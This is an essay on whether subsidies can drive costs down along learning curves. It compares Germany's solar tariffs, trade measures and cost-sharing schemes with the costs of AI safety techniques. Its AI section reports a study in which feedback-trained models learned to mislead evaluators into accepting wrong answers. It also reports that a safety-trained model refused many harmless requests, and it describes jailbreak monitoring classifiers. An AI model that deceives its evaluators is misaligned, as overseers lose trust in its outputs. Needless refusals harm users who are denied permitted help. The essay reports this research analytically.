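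The $3.86 estimate is very uncertain. Its statistical range runs from $1.97 to $33.89 because the underlying studies estimate only imprecisely how strongly buyers respond to a subsidy. Hahn and colleagues also assume that production causes the whole fall in cost and that no company keeps what it learns to itself, which they call an optimistic reading. If only half of the fall comes from production, the true figure is between $1.45 and $3.86. They value a tonne of carbon dioxide at $193, and a lower value would reduce the return further.

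A country with a small share can still gain by paying alone. Hahn and colleagues looked at a programme in Kenya that offered households about $30 towards a more efficient charcoal stove, which cut emissions by about 7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per stove. If the United States had paid for it, Americans alone would have gained $37 for each dollar of net cost, and the world $323. Here s is small, but W is very large compared with C. The result depends on how much of the climate damage would have fallen on the American economy, because most of the subsidy comes back as future tax revenue. It also depends on the stoves cutting emissions, and in the same analysis a stove programme in India raised them.

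### Did it take a worldwide effort?

In 2013 Mercure and colleagues thought that making renewable power cheap would take more capacity than Germany "or even the whole of Europe" could install, and that "only a concerted global climate policy effort" could bring costs down. They warned other countries against waiting for someone else to do it.

They based this on a simulation of the world's electricity supply up to 2050, with 21 regions and 24 technologies. Investors in the model choose what looks cheapest to them, and small industries can only expand slowly. In one scenario, only rich countries adopt high carbon prices, subsidies and feed-in tariffs. Poorer countries still install almost none of the new technologies because coal remains cheaper, and by 2050 the world's power stations emit about three times as much carbon dioxide as in 1990. When every region adopts the same policies, emissions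 fall to 46 percent below the 1990 level.

No such worldwide policy followed, but solar power became cheap anyway. In the most ambitious scenario, with feed-in tariffs everywhere and a ban on new Chinese coal plants without carbon capture, the cost of solar electricity falls by more than half between 2008 and 2050. After adjusting for inflation, the price of solar modules actually fell by 91 percent between 2004 and 2019. The comparison is rough because modules are only part of the cost of solar electricity, but the forecast was clearly too pessimistic.

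Mercure and colleagues were closer to the truth about Germany and Europe. According to Newbery's figures, Germany had 37 percent of the world's installed solar capacity at the end of 2010, and Germany, Italy, France and Britain together had 47 percent. World capacity then grew fivefold in five years. The four European countries accounted for 28 percent of that growth, while China, Japan and the United States accounted for just over half. Many countries therefore paid to bring costs down, but most of them joined for their own reasons and without a common plan.

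The simulation could not have predicted this, because Mercure and colleagues fixed each region's policies in advance. When rich countries act alone in the model, China's policies do not change in response. In reality, European demand gave China a solar industry, which gave Chinese governments a reason to subsidise panels at home. A country that pays for the early part of the curve can change what other countries want to do, and this effect may be larger than the fall in cost that it pays for directly.

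Because China joined in, nobody knows whether Europe could have finished making solar power cheap if it had paid alone.

### Other reasons for paying early

Germany probably did not meet the condition for paying alone if its only gain was cheaper panels. Its bill was €110 billion and its share of the world's purchases was 3 percent, so the world would have to gain more than €3.5 trillion for German buyers to get the money back. Excluding the part of the bill that went to German panel owners as profit lowers the threshold, but even half of €3.5 trillion is far more than anyone could have counted on in 2000.

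Olson's theory also applies inside countries, because a government does not weigh costs and benefits for the country as a whole. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake is more likely to organise than a large group whose members each lose a little. Few German households would campaign about €96 a year, but panel owners and people who worked in the industry had enough at stake to campaign for the subsidies. Energy-intensive companies would have been the most powerful opponents, but their exemptions from the surcharge gave them little reason to object. Because tariffs were guaranteed for twenty years, a later government could cut them for new panels but not for existing ones.

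Mistaken forecasts probably explain much of the size of the bill. The government hoped for a lasting industry, which would have increased Germany's share of the benefit. It also underestimated how fast panels would get cheaper, and so paid for far more of them than it had planned. Overestimating how fast a technology will get cheaper can also raise the bill. In the invented example, a government that expects a learning rate of 25 percent and gets 15 faces a bill nearly eight times as large as planned.

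Even weak concern for others can change the decision. In the example, the country that buys a twentieth of the panels would pay $30 billion, gain $20 billion and give buyers elsewhere about $377 billion. Paying alone becomes worthwhile if its voters value a dollar of benefit to foreigners at 3 cents. German politicians did speak of a duty to other countries, and a motive this weak would be hard to detect in what they said or did.

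A sense of responsibility for past emissions explains less. Germany produced about 5 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions between 1950 and 2013, according to the data in *Evaluating the case for supporting renewable electricity*, and its panels provided 21 percent of the learning benefit. The United States produced 25 percent of the emissions and provided 11 percent of the benefit. A fair share by that measure would have been about a quarter of what Germany contributed.

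## Keeping the gains at home or sharing the cost

Germany's solar tariff paid for any panel on a German roof, wherever it was made, and no other country owed Germany anything for the lower prices that followed. A government that wants a better bargain can try to keep more of the benefit at home or persuade other countries to share the cost. Most governments that subsidised solar power later tried to keep the benefit at home through rules about where equipment must come from, taxes on imports and subsidies for factories. Agreements to share the cost have been rarer, and the most successful ones concern other technologies.

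### Local content rules

A local content rule limits a subsidy to buyers who use enough equipment made in the country. *Industrial policy and global public goods provision* (Andres, 2024) gives several examples. France required 60 percent local content for its solar tariff between 2002 and 2012, India required the same share for solar tenders from 2011 to 2017, and China required 40 percent for wind turbines as early as 1997.

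A local content rule stops subsidy money from going to foreign factories, but buyers pay for it. If local panels cost 20 percent more, the same money buys a sixth fewer of them. The rule can also break trade law. Fischer's *Strategic subsidies for green goods* describes how Ontario, Canada, attached a local content rule to its feed-in tariff. The European Union, Japan and others complained to the World Trade Organization, which struck the policy down. Andres also cites recent evidence that local content rules alone are not enough to build an industry.

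How long a country keeps an early lead may depend on the product. *Policy competition in clean technology* (2018) argues that simple products are easy to copy, so countries that enter late compete by building bigger factories. A solar system takes only about six main production steps, and in a 2011 survey 57 percent of developers and installers named cost as their main reason for choosing a panel. Electric cars have many more parts and vary more, so by this argument latecomers should have to compete through research, and early leaders should keep their advantage longer. That prediction has not held up well, since Chinese factories now make most of the world's electric cars. The paper also makes a political argument that has held up better, which is that companies stop defending the subsidies and start asking for tariffs once they lose their lead.

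### Tariffs

The United States began taxing Chinese solar cells in 2012. According to Gerarden and colleagues, the anti-dumping duties ranged from 18 to 32 percent for large manufacturers that took part in the investigation and reached about 250 percent for the rest. The European Union set duties of 27 to 65 percent for large manufacturers that cooperated, but in December 2013 it agreed to exempt companies that sold above a minimum price and within a quota.

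Chinese manufacturers moved some of their production to Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, and these countries came to dominate American solar imports. The United States responded with tariffs on more countries, including a 30 percent tariff in 2018 on cells and panels from all the major exporters. In 2024 it doubled a separate tariff on Chinese cells and panels to 50 percent. The European Union instead dropped its duties in 2018, after SolarWorld's insolvency had left it with no large manufacturer to protect.

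A tariff can benefit the country that sets it if foreign sellers absorb part of it by lowering their prices. Houde and Wang, whose study Gerarden and colleagues review, found that prices for American home solar systems instead rose by more than the tariff between 2012 and 2018. American manufacturers gained far less than buyers lost, and counting the environmental damage made the total loss about ten times larger. Bollinger, Gillingham and others found that American manufacturers benefited, but Americans also installed fewer panels. Panel assembly revived in the United States after 2018, largely through foreign investment, but the country still depended heavily on imported cells.

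### What the world market saved buyers

In *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains*, Helveston, He and Davidson (2022) estimated what buyers would have paid for solar modules if the United States, Germany and China had each gradually stopped learning from the others. They fitted a learning curve for each country, using worldwide solar capacity and the price of silicon to explain module prices. They then recalculated prices, replacing worldwide capacity with a weighted sum of worldwide capacity and the country's own. The weight shifts entirely to the country's own capacity over ten years, starting in 2006 for the United States and Germany and in 2007 for China.

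| | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 26% | 20% | 33% |
| Actual module price in 2020, per watt | $0.42 | $0.36 | $0.25 |
| Price in 2020 with national learning only, per watt | $0.88 | $0.65 | $0.39 |
| Buyers' savings from the world market, 2008 to 2020 ($ billion) | 24 | 7 | 36 |
| Statistical range ($ billion) | 19 to 31 | 5 to 9 | 26 to 45 |

Helveston and colleagues corrected the article in May 2023. The savings up to 2020 stayed the same, but some projections to 2030 changed because they had used too high a target for American solar capacity. In the corrected version, modules cost 20 to 30 percent more in 2030 if the three countries separate their markets starting in 2020. The extra cost to buyers over the decade is $15 billion if solar grows at its recent pace and $29 billion (originally $36 billion) if it grows fast enough to meet climate targets.

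Even China, with by far the largest solar industry, saved money by learning from the rest of the world. Germany saved the least, $7 billion, partly because it bought many of its panels before they became cheap. Those savings are a small return on a bill of more than €110 billion.

These estimates describe a much more complete separation than any tariff could produce. A tariff on panels does not stop engineers from changing jobs or machine builders from selling abroad. Helveston and colleagues also assume that each country would have installed just as many panels at the higher price. Americans would surely have bought fewer at 88 cents per watt than at 42, which makes the savings look too large, although fewer purchases would also have slowed learning. The estimates also leave out the costs of building a complete supply chain in each country and of retaliation, both of which would make the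 savings larger. When the United States taxed Chinese panels, China taxed American polysilicon, and American producers, who had been leading world suppliers, lost their main customers.

### Subsidising power or factories

The Inflation Reduction Act, which the US Congress passed in 2022, subsidised the use and manufacture of solar and wind equipment. Power producers could claim 2.75 cents per kilowatt-hour, about a fifth of the average retail price of electricity. Manufacturers could claim about 14 cents per watt for a standard solar module, roughly 30 percent of its American price. *Green Industrial Policy in a Globalized Economy* (Hong, 2025) compares the two subsidies in a model of 18 countries and regions that trade solar and wind equipment.

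Hong expresses welfare as a change in consumption, counting both the cost of the subsidies and the benefit of lower carbon emissions. A gain of 0.05 percent is worth as much to people as an extra 5 cents for every $100 they spend. The figures cover the period up to 2100.

| Policy | World CO2 emissions | US welfare | World welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy subsidy only | -0.16% | -0.04% | +0.03% |
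| Equipment subsidy only | -0.27% | +0.08% | about 0 |
| Both | -0.63% | +0.05% | +0.03% |
| Both, plus a 50% tariff on solar equipment from China and Southeast Asia | -0.66% | +0.05% | +0.03% |
| Both, in the United States, China and the European Union | -2.97% | +0.33% | +0.14% |

The energy subsidy costs Americans money because they import most of the equipment. In 2021 imports met 83 percent of American demand for solar equipment. When the subsidy leads Americans to build more solar farms, most of the orders go to foreign factories, which charge slightly more and gain experience that lowers their future costs. American real income falls by 0.06 percent, and the climate benefit offsets only part of that loss. As happened on a larger scale with Germany's subsidies, people elsewhere get the climate benefit without paying for the subsidy, and exporters of equipment earn more.

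With the equipment subsidy, the experience builds up in American factories instead. Their share of the world's solar equipment production rises from 2 percent to a peak of 21 percent. The extra supply lowers prices worldwide, so countries that import equipment gain too. China, India and Southeast Asia lose sales and learn more slowly. Their income losses outweigh the other countries' gains because production has moved away from the places that were best at it. World real income therefore falls by 0.03 percent, though the benefit of lower emissions roughly offsets this loss.

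The two subsidies work better together than separately, because American factories are ready to supply the demand that the energy subsidy creates. America's share of solar equipment production peaks at 32 percent, but it slowly returns to its starting level after the subsidies end in 2031. Hong finds much the same when the subsidies last twenty years, so in this model a country has to keep paying to keep the industry. The best policy for the United States alone would be a 40 percent equipment subsidy and no energy subsidy, which raises American welfare by about 0.14 percent and leaves world welfare unchanged.

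Hong's main results assume that factories learn only from production in their own country. Solar know-how has crossed borders easily, so the American gain from the equipment subsidy is probably smaller than 0.08 percent. When Hong assumes that learning spreads freely, that gain shrinks and the energy subsidy benefits the world more. The energy subsidy still makes Americans worse off. Hahn and colleagues, by contrast, estimated that Americans get back $1.18 for each public dollar spent on home solar. One reason for the difference is that Hong counts only the benefits of reducing carbon dioxide, not those of cleaner local air.

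Hong assumed that the act's credits would last until 2031, but Congress cut them back in July 2025. Homeowners who buy solar panels have received no credit since the end of that year. A new solar or wind farm qualifies only if construction began by 4 July 2026 or if it is running by the end of 2027, though projects that already qualify keep their credits. Manufacturers of solar components keep their credits in full until the end of 2029 and at falling rates until 2032, while manufacturers of wind components lose theirs after 2027. New restrictions also exclude many companies with ties to China.

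Congress therefore cut the subsidy that, in Hong's model, mostly helps foreigners, and kept much of the one that helps Americans. The remaining solar subsidies are close to the equipment-only case. American factories would gain less of the world market than under the original act, because fewer Americans will buy solar panels.

### When a new competitor helps both countries

Helveston and colleagues treat a divided market as a loss for everyone, but Andres describes a case in which temporarily dividing the market can benefit both sides by creating a competitor.

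Andres uses algebra, but the argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose two countries, a leader and a follower, each have one panel manufacturer. The leader's manufacturer can make a panel for $10. The follower's has no experience and spends $14. In each country, the number of panels people buy is 20 minus the price in dollars.

With free trade, the leader's manufacturer charges just under $14, because its rival cannot match that price. Each country buys 6 panels, and the leader's manufacturer earns nearly $4 in profit per panel. The follower's manufacturer sells nothing and learns nothing, so the same thing happens in the next period.

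Now suppose the countries do not trade in the first period. Each manufacturer is the only seller in its home market, and prices rise to $15 in the leading country and $17 in the follower. People buy only 8 panels in all. But the follower's manufacturer gains experience, and its cost falls to $10. When trade opens in the second period, competition pushes the price down to $10 and people buy 20 panels.

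| Policy over two periods | Gain to the leader | Gain to the follower | Panels bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | $132 | $36 | 24 |
| No trade at first, then free trade | $87.50 | $63.50 | 28 |
| Free trade, and the follower subsidises its manufacturer | $100 | $100 | 40 |

The gains in the table are consumer surplus plus profits and exclude any climate benefit. Protection gains the follower $27.50 and costs the leader $44.50, but people buy four more panels. The world gains overall if each extra panel avoids more than $4.25 of climate damage. The leader gains only if its own share of that benefit is more than about $11 per extra panel, which is more than a panel costs to make. In Andres's model the two countries share the climate benefit equally. A real country like Germany would receive only a small part of it, so it would rarely gain from another country's protection.

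A subsidy to the follower's manufacturer works much better. If the follower's government offers just under $4 per panel, its manufacturer can threaten to sell for about $10, and the leader's manufacturer has to cut its price to match. The leader's manufacturer still makes all the sales, so the follower never pays the subsidy. The leader loses $32 compared with free trade, but people buy 16 more panels, so the leader gains overall if each extra panel brings it more than $2 of climate benefit. Andres concludes that a free-trade agreement for clean technology is most likely to help if it allows production subsidies.

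Andres and Helveston reach opposite conclusions about protection because they leave out different things. In Andres's model the leader has stopped learning, so no learning is lost when its market shrinks. Helveston and colleagues count that lost learning but ignore the markup a dominant manufacturer can charge. For solar panels, lost learning probably matters more than the markup, because buyers had more than one supplier even in 2000, and the ten largest manufacturers' share of the market fell from 88 percent that year to 53 percent in 2015.

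China's history resembles the last row of the table more than the second. Chinese cities subsidised factories that sold into open European markets, although the cities actually had to pay the subsidies because their manufacturers took most of the sales. Andres notes that China is now the leader and that Europe and the United States might be the followers. But by this argument, they have little reason to subsidise factories today, because Chinese manufacturers have been selling at a loss and have no excess profit for a new competitor to remove.

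### Why governments may subsidise too little

Trade rules restrict manufacturing subsidies more tightly than subsidies for buyers, on the theory that governments tend to overspend on their own industries. Fischer argues that governments may spend too little on clean technology. In her model, a few manufacturers in Europe, the United States and China sell in one another's markets and to the rest of the world, which has no climate policy. A manufacturing subsidy lowers the price everywhere. Part of the benefit goes to foreign buyers, and the subsidising country's exporters earn less per unit, so its government subsidises less than would be best for the world.

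Valuing the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $30, Fischer estimates that the best possible subsidies in the three producing regions bring the world a gain of about $20 billion. The subsidies the three governments choose out of self-interest bring almost $15 billion. If trade rules allow only subsidies for buyers, the gain drops below $10 billion. The producing countries do better under that restriction, while the rest of the world and the climate do worse.

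This conclusion depends on what governments want. When Fischer assumes that governments give manufacturers' profits double weight, and leaves climate damage out of the model, their subsidies make the world worse off than no subsidies, so restricting them makes sense. Many governments probably favour their manufacturers, but climate damage is also real, so whether restrictions make sense depends on which effect is larger. Fischer also uses data from wind turbines and assumes only eight manufacturers, all equally efficient. That is why more production anywhere helps in her model, whereas in Hong's it matters whether an experienced factory or a new one produces.

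Fischer also lets the three governments pay for clean equipment in the rest of the world. This spending helps every manufacturer, including foreign competitors, so each government would rather the others paid. Europe, the largest exporter in the model, starts to contribute only when it values carbon damage at $30 to $40 per tonne, and the United States and China start at about $60.

### Pooling money for research

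In June 2015 a group that included David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, and the economist Nicholas Stern proposed the Global Apollo Programme. Its "one aim only", as quoted in *Evaluating the case for supporting renewable electricity*, was to make renewable energy cheaper than fossil fuels. Each country that joined would spend 0.02 percent of its national income on research, development and demonstration every year for ten years. If all the large economies had joined, the total would have been about $15 billion a year.

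Germany would have contributed about €0.6 billion a year, roughly a fifteenth of what its electricity customers paid for solar power in 2015. Each country would have chosen how to spend its money, guided by a joint list of research targets. Joining would have obliged a country to pay whatever the results, and countries that stayed out could still have used them. The programme never started in that form.

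Many of the governments it had hoped to attract instead joined Mission Innovation, which began at the Paris climate conference five months later. By 2018 its members were 22 countries and the European Union. They had pledged to double their public spending on clean energy research within five years, from about $15 billion a year. Spending rose, but by well under half. When the members renewed the initiative in 2021, they organised it around joint projects and dropped the collective promise to double spending.

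Each member of Mission Innovation chose its own baseline and its own definition of clean energy research. A country that fell short faced no penalty and could still read what the others published. The pledge was easy to sign because governments spent the money mainly on their own laboratories and companies and so kept part of the benefit. For the same reason, it is hard to know how much of the increase would have happened without the pledge.

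*Evaluating the case for supporting renewable electricity* gives Mission Innovation as an example of countries jointly funding an immature technology. But the paper's calculations are about learning from installed panels. Mission Innovation did not buy any panels, so its pledge covered only part of what Germany paid for.

### Treaties about technology

Barrett asked in a 2006 article whether treaties on technology could succeed where treaties on emissions had struggled. He considered a pair of treaties, one to share the cost of research and one to get countries to adopt the result. According to Andres's summary, he concluded that they would face the same difficulties as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits. The exception is a breakthrough technology with increasing returns, which becomes more attractive as more countries use it.

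The two treaties depend on each other. Few countries will adopt a new technology that costs them more than they themselves gain from it, however successful the research is. Governments can foresee this, so they have little reason to pay for the research.

With increasing returns, each country that adopts a technology makes adoption more worthwhile for the others. Suppose ten countries could each gain $6 billion by adopting a technology. It costs a country $10 billion to adopt alone, but $1 billion less for every other country that also adopts. The first country would lose $4 billion, so none wants to start. If six adopt together, each pays $5 billion and comes out $1 billion ahead. A seventh would then come out $2 billion ahead, and the rest would have more reason to follow. A treaty that takes effect only once six countries have ratified it can therefore succeed without any punishment, because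 no country risks acting alone and none wants to leave afterwards.

Barrett's work on earlier treaties describes a similar case. Governments tried for years to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but they could rarely catch a ship doing it. In the 1970s they agreed instead to require new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and a ship without them could not enter the ports of countries that had joined the agreement. As more countries joined, a tanker that broke the rule became less useful to its owner.

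Solar panels also become more attractive as more countries buy them, but a country that refused to buy expensive panels in 2004 could buy cheap ones later, whereas a shipowner who refused to install the tanks lost business. A solar treaty would have had to make countries pay while panels were still expensive, because they would have bought cheap panels without a treaty.

Economists disagree about whether such payments could be negotiated. Andres reports that Hoel and de Zeeuw found that a large coalition of countries can remain stable if research also lowers the cost of adoption. Harstad pointed out that a country may invest less in clean technology because it expects others to demand deeper emission cuts from it in the next round of talks, once the investment has made cuts cheaper for it. No treaty tested these ideas on solar power.

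### Paying on delivery

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or exists only in small quantities, if it meets agreed conditions. The best-known example is for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to the scheme, which began in 2009.

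A manufacturer that joined had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 per dose. In return, the fund paid it an extra $3.50 or so on its early doses. The plan was for 200 million doses a year, and each manufacturer's share of the fund matched its share of that total. One that promised 30 million doses a year could collect 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, enough to cover the extra payment on about 64 million of the 300 million doses it would deliver over ten years. The fund paid only after the vaccine had met the required standard and a poor country had asked for it.

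The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that three vaccines had qualified and that more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. It is less certain how much of this the commitment caused. GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer had almost finished developing their vaccines when it began, so the commitment probably did more to get factories built and hold down the price than to produce new inventions. It worked partly because experts already knew how to test such a vaccine. A similar commitment for an AI safety technique would first need a test that both buyers and developers trusted.

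Free-riding remained among the donors. Italy alone provided more than 40 percent of the money, while most rich countries gave nothing to the fund.

Germany's feed-in tariff was also a promise to pay on delivery, since panel owners received money only for the electricity they produced. But the vaccine fund's donors could owe no more than $1.5 billion, while Germany promised its tariff to everyone who installed a panel and found out the total afterwards. The vaccine manufacturers also had to accept a low price for later doses in exchange for the high price of the early ones. Germany required no such commitment and relied on competition to bring prices down, which worked for solar panels but might not have worked for a product with only two manufacturers.

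Carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, now has a similar scheme. In 2022 the payments company Stripe, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Shopify and the consultancy McKinsey promised to spend $925 million on carbon removal by 2030 through a joint buyer called Frontier. Frontier pays young companies in advance for small amounts, but under its larger contracts it pays only for tonnes already removed. In 2023 it agreed to pay $53 million to Charm Industrial, which turns plant waste into oil and pumps it underground. The contract covers 112,000 tonnes by 2030, at about $470 per tonne.

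Most of the carbon removal in Frontier's larger contracts has not been delivered yet, so Frontier's effect on costs is unknown. It wants to help methods that could eventually cost less than $100 per tonne. Every company with a climate target would benefit from that price, but only a few are paying $470 per tonne now, and most of the others have no legal duty to buy any removal.

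## Whether AI safety techniques get cheaper as solar panels did

Frontier pays for tonnes of carbon dioxide removed, and Germany paid for kilowatt-hours of solar electricity. AI safety has no such unit, because developers pay for several different things. They train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and they test new models for dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone build a weapon. They also use interpretability tools to inspect a model's internal calculations, and they monitor conversations to catch misuse that training failed to prevent.

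The safety tax is the extra spending, delay or lost performance that a developer accepts to make a model safer. The spending covers the research needed to find a technique, and the computing power and staff time needed to apply it. Some of these burdens occur once and others are permanent. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even a solved problem may need a smaller investment forever.

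### Lost performance

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what a reasoning model loses when it learns to refuse harmful requests. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. They trained a model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two sets of refusals, one with short refusals that always followed the same pattern and one with refusals that contained long reasoning. They then tested the model on maths and science problems and 1,000 new harmful questions.

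| Stage of the model | Correct answers to maths and science problems | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 41% | 17% |
| After reasoning training | 63% | 60% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32% | 1% |
| After safety training with reasoned refusals | 56% | 31% |

The safety training took less than 15 minutes on eight processors, so computing added little to its cost. The main drawback was lower accuracy. Training on short refusals made the model almost perfectly safe but reduced its accuracy by 31 percentage points. Training on reasoned refusals reduced accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions.

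In November 2026 Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reported a method that nearly removes the loss of reasoning. Each step of training changes the model slightly in whatever direction improves its score, and the direction that improves safety sometimes harms reasoning. The method compares the two directions at every step. When they conflict, it uses

new safety step = S - [(S·R) / (R·R)] × R

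S is the direction that improves safety, and R is the direction that improves reasoning. They conflict when their dot product, S·R, is negative. If S is three steps east and one step south, and R is one step north, training moves the model three steps east and leaves out the step south. The guarantee that this won't harm reasoning is exact only for very small steps.

The average score for maths, coding and general knowledge slipped from 65.5 to 64.8 percent in a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. An earlier method called STAR-1 lowered the same model's average by 4 points. A model twice the size improved slightly. But the smaller model fell from 40 to 34 percent on one coding test. It also seems to have become far too cautious, so some of the drawback of safety training has shifted from reasoning to needless refusals. Its safety scores match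 those of a version that refused 48 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 5 percent before training. Adding harmless examples to the training cut this to 22 percent but made the model slightly easier to misuse.

### Computing

Monitoring costs money every time someone uses a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a monitoring system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The classifiers are smaller AI models that read prompts and answers and block any that break a set of written rules. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also added 23.7 percent to the computing cost and made Claude refuse another 0.38 percent of ordinary requests.

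A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the extra computing was about 1 percent and that needless refusals had fallen by 87 percent. The redesign started with a classifier that reads the question and answer together, which catches more attacks but needs 50 percent more computing. Engineers then put a probe in front of it, a simple formula applied to calculations that Claude already makes while writing its answer. The probe needs little computing, and only suspicious conversations reach the classifier.

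For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, the tax would fall from $237 million to about $10 million. The comparison slightly overstates the saving, since the 1 percent refers to Claude Opus 4, a large model, and the same classifiers would probably add a larger share to the cost of a small one. Even so, Anthropic achieved this reduction with a better design, while a technology with solar's 20 percent learning rate would need about 14 doublings of cumulative production, a nearly 20,000-fold increase, to get that much cheaper.

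*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the idea of reserving expensive safeguards for the few tasks that need them. If a very safe system costs ten times as much to run but handles only 1 percent of tasks, the average cost rises by 9 percent. This saving depends on a cheap way of finding the dangerous 1 percent, and attackers will try to make their requests look like the other 99 percent.

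### Tests

Testing has become more expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one academic group spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine sets of tasks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and running every test eight times to measure this would cost about $320,000. Most of these tasks measure general ability, but tests for dangerous abilities increasingly use long tasks too.

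Researchers have made older tests, which use a fixed list of questions, much cheaper. They can drop most of the questions and still rank the models in nearly the same order, which cuts the cost by a factor of 100 to 200. The best comparable shortcut for testing agents cuts the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, because every task is long.

General AI progress both lowers and raises the cost of safety testing. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, so repeating last year's test on last year's model soon costs very little. But testers need to assess the newest models, and Cottier thinks doing so thoroughly may cost millions of dollars a year. Testers also have to let models work for longer. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute,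 found that how capable an agent appears depends on the limit on its computing power.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR, an American research organisation, had recently added longer tasks to its tests, but the best models completed nearly all of them, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR now considers its measurements unreliable for tasks that take a human expert more than 16 hours. Designing longer tasks takes experts' time, and somebody has to do it again for the next generation of models.

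Part of the expense is avoidable. Hugging Face points out that developers, universities, auditors and journalists often pay separately to run the same tests on the same models, then publish only a final score. If they shared detailed results in a common format, others could build on them.

### Staff time and delay

Staff time is the hardest part of the tax to measure, because developers publish little about it. Anthropic reports that people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking its new classifiers, roughly one person's working year, but this excludes the time spent designing them. General AI progress does save staff time. Anthropic trained its first classifiers on examples written by an AI model, and Sun and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade their model's answers. Other developers can buy such help at the same price, so this saving spreads easily.

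In a recent example of delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model act as people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build later ones.

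Such waits may well get longer. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory testing period that starts at 10 days and could rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to appear. Faster tests would shorten the wait for a given model. But Anthropic's six weeks cannot replace a competitor's own wait, and the competitor benefits only from what Anthropic learns in that time and publishes.

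### No measured learning curve

Nobody has measured a learning curve for an AI safety technique. Measuring one requires a product that stays roughly the same while people make more of it. A watt of solar capacity does the same job today as in 1980, but a safeguard that stopped last year's attacks may not stop this year's. The existing measurements are before-and-after comparisons, mostly by the people who developed the new method.

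In the two best-documented cases, the loss of reasoning and the cost of monitoring, the improvement came from research. Use also helped somewhat, since Anthropic found the weaknesses in its first classifiers by having people attack them and measured needless refusals on real conversations. Large orders for solar panels also paid for large factories, which lowered the cost of each panel. Safety techniques have no obvious equivalent, so subsidizing their use would probably lower their cost less than Germany's tariff lowered the cost of panels. There is a stronger case for paying for research than for subsidizing use.

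### When cheap is not cheap enough

A solar subsidy can end once panels cost no more than the established alternative, because buyers then save money. The alternative to many safety techniques is to do nothing, which is free. A monitor that adds 1 percent to the computing bill still costs more than no monitor. It pays for itself only if customers, courts or regulators reward the developer for having it.

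A technique that also makes the product better can spread without any such reward, as training on human feedback did. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described its modern form in 2017, partly as a way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down as a formula. A person picks the better of two attempts at a task. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the AI system then practises until its attempts get high predicted scores. In an early demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour.

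In 2022 OpenAI used the method on language models. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training the largest version this way took less than 2 percent of the computation that GPT-3 had needed. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT later that year, and its competitors soon trained their own chatbots in similar ways without needing a government to pay them.

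The method made OpenAI's models worse at some standard language tests, although mixing in some of the original training text recovered much of the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites later work that found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Customers evidently cared more about getting useful answers than about these losses. Researchers also simplified the method. Direct preference optimisation, published in 2023, learns from people's choices without the second model, and developers now often use AI models to do the rating.

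Later work found serious limits to training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people approve of, even when those answers are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave evaluators a few minutes to check a model's answers. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks but was better at convincing the evaluators, who accepted more of its wrong answers. A developer can therefore gain from human feedback when the public does not, whereas a solar panel avoids emissions whenever it produces electricity, so its owner and the public benefit together.

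The benefit can also fade, and developers had to redo part of the safety work when reasoning models arrived. Sun and colleagues explain that older training methods, including this one, check only the final answer, while a reasoning model can write out harmful details before refusing. When Huang and colleagues taught reasoning to a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, its share of harmful answers rose from 17 to 60 percent.

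Training on human feedback made AI systems easier to steer, but it also helped turn them into a successful product, which intensified the race to build stronger ones. Safety researchers still disagree about whether it made the world safer. Its history shows that a technique can spread quickly when developers profit from it, and that they then keep improving the profitable part.

### What other developers can copy

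Published methods spread even more easily than solar know-how did. Sun and colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University and Chinese companies, used public training data and an American model as the grader to improve models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Huang and colleagues, in Atlanta, put their short refusals online for anyone to use. Neither group had to buy a production line or hire away a rival's engineers.

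Applying a free method still costs money. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 processors for the largest DeepSeek model, which has 671 billion parameters, and a laboratory that can read the paper may not be able to afford that many.

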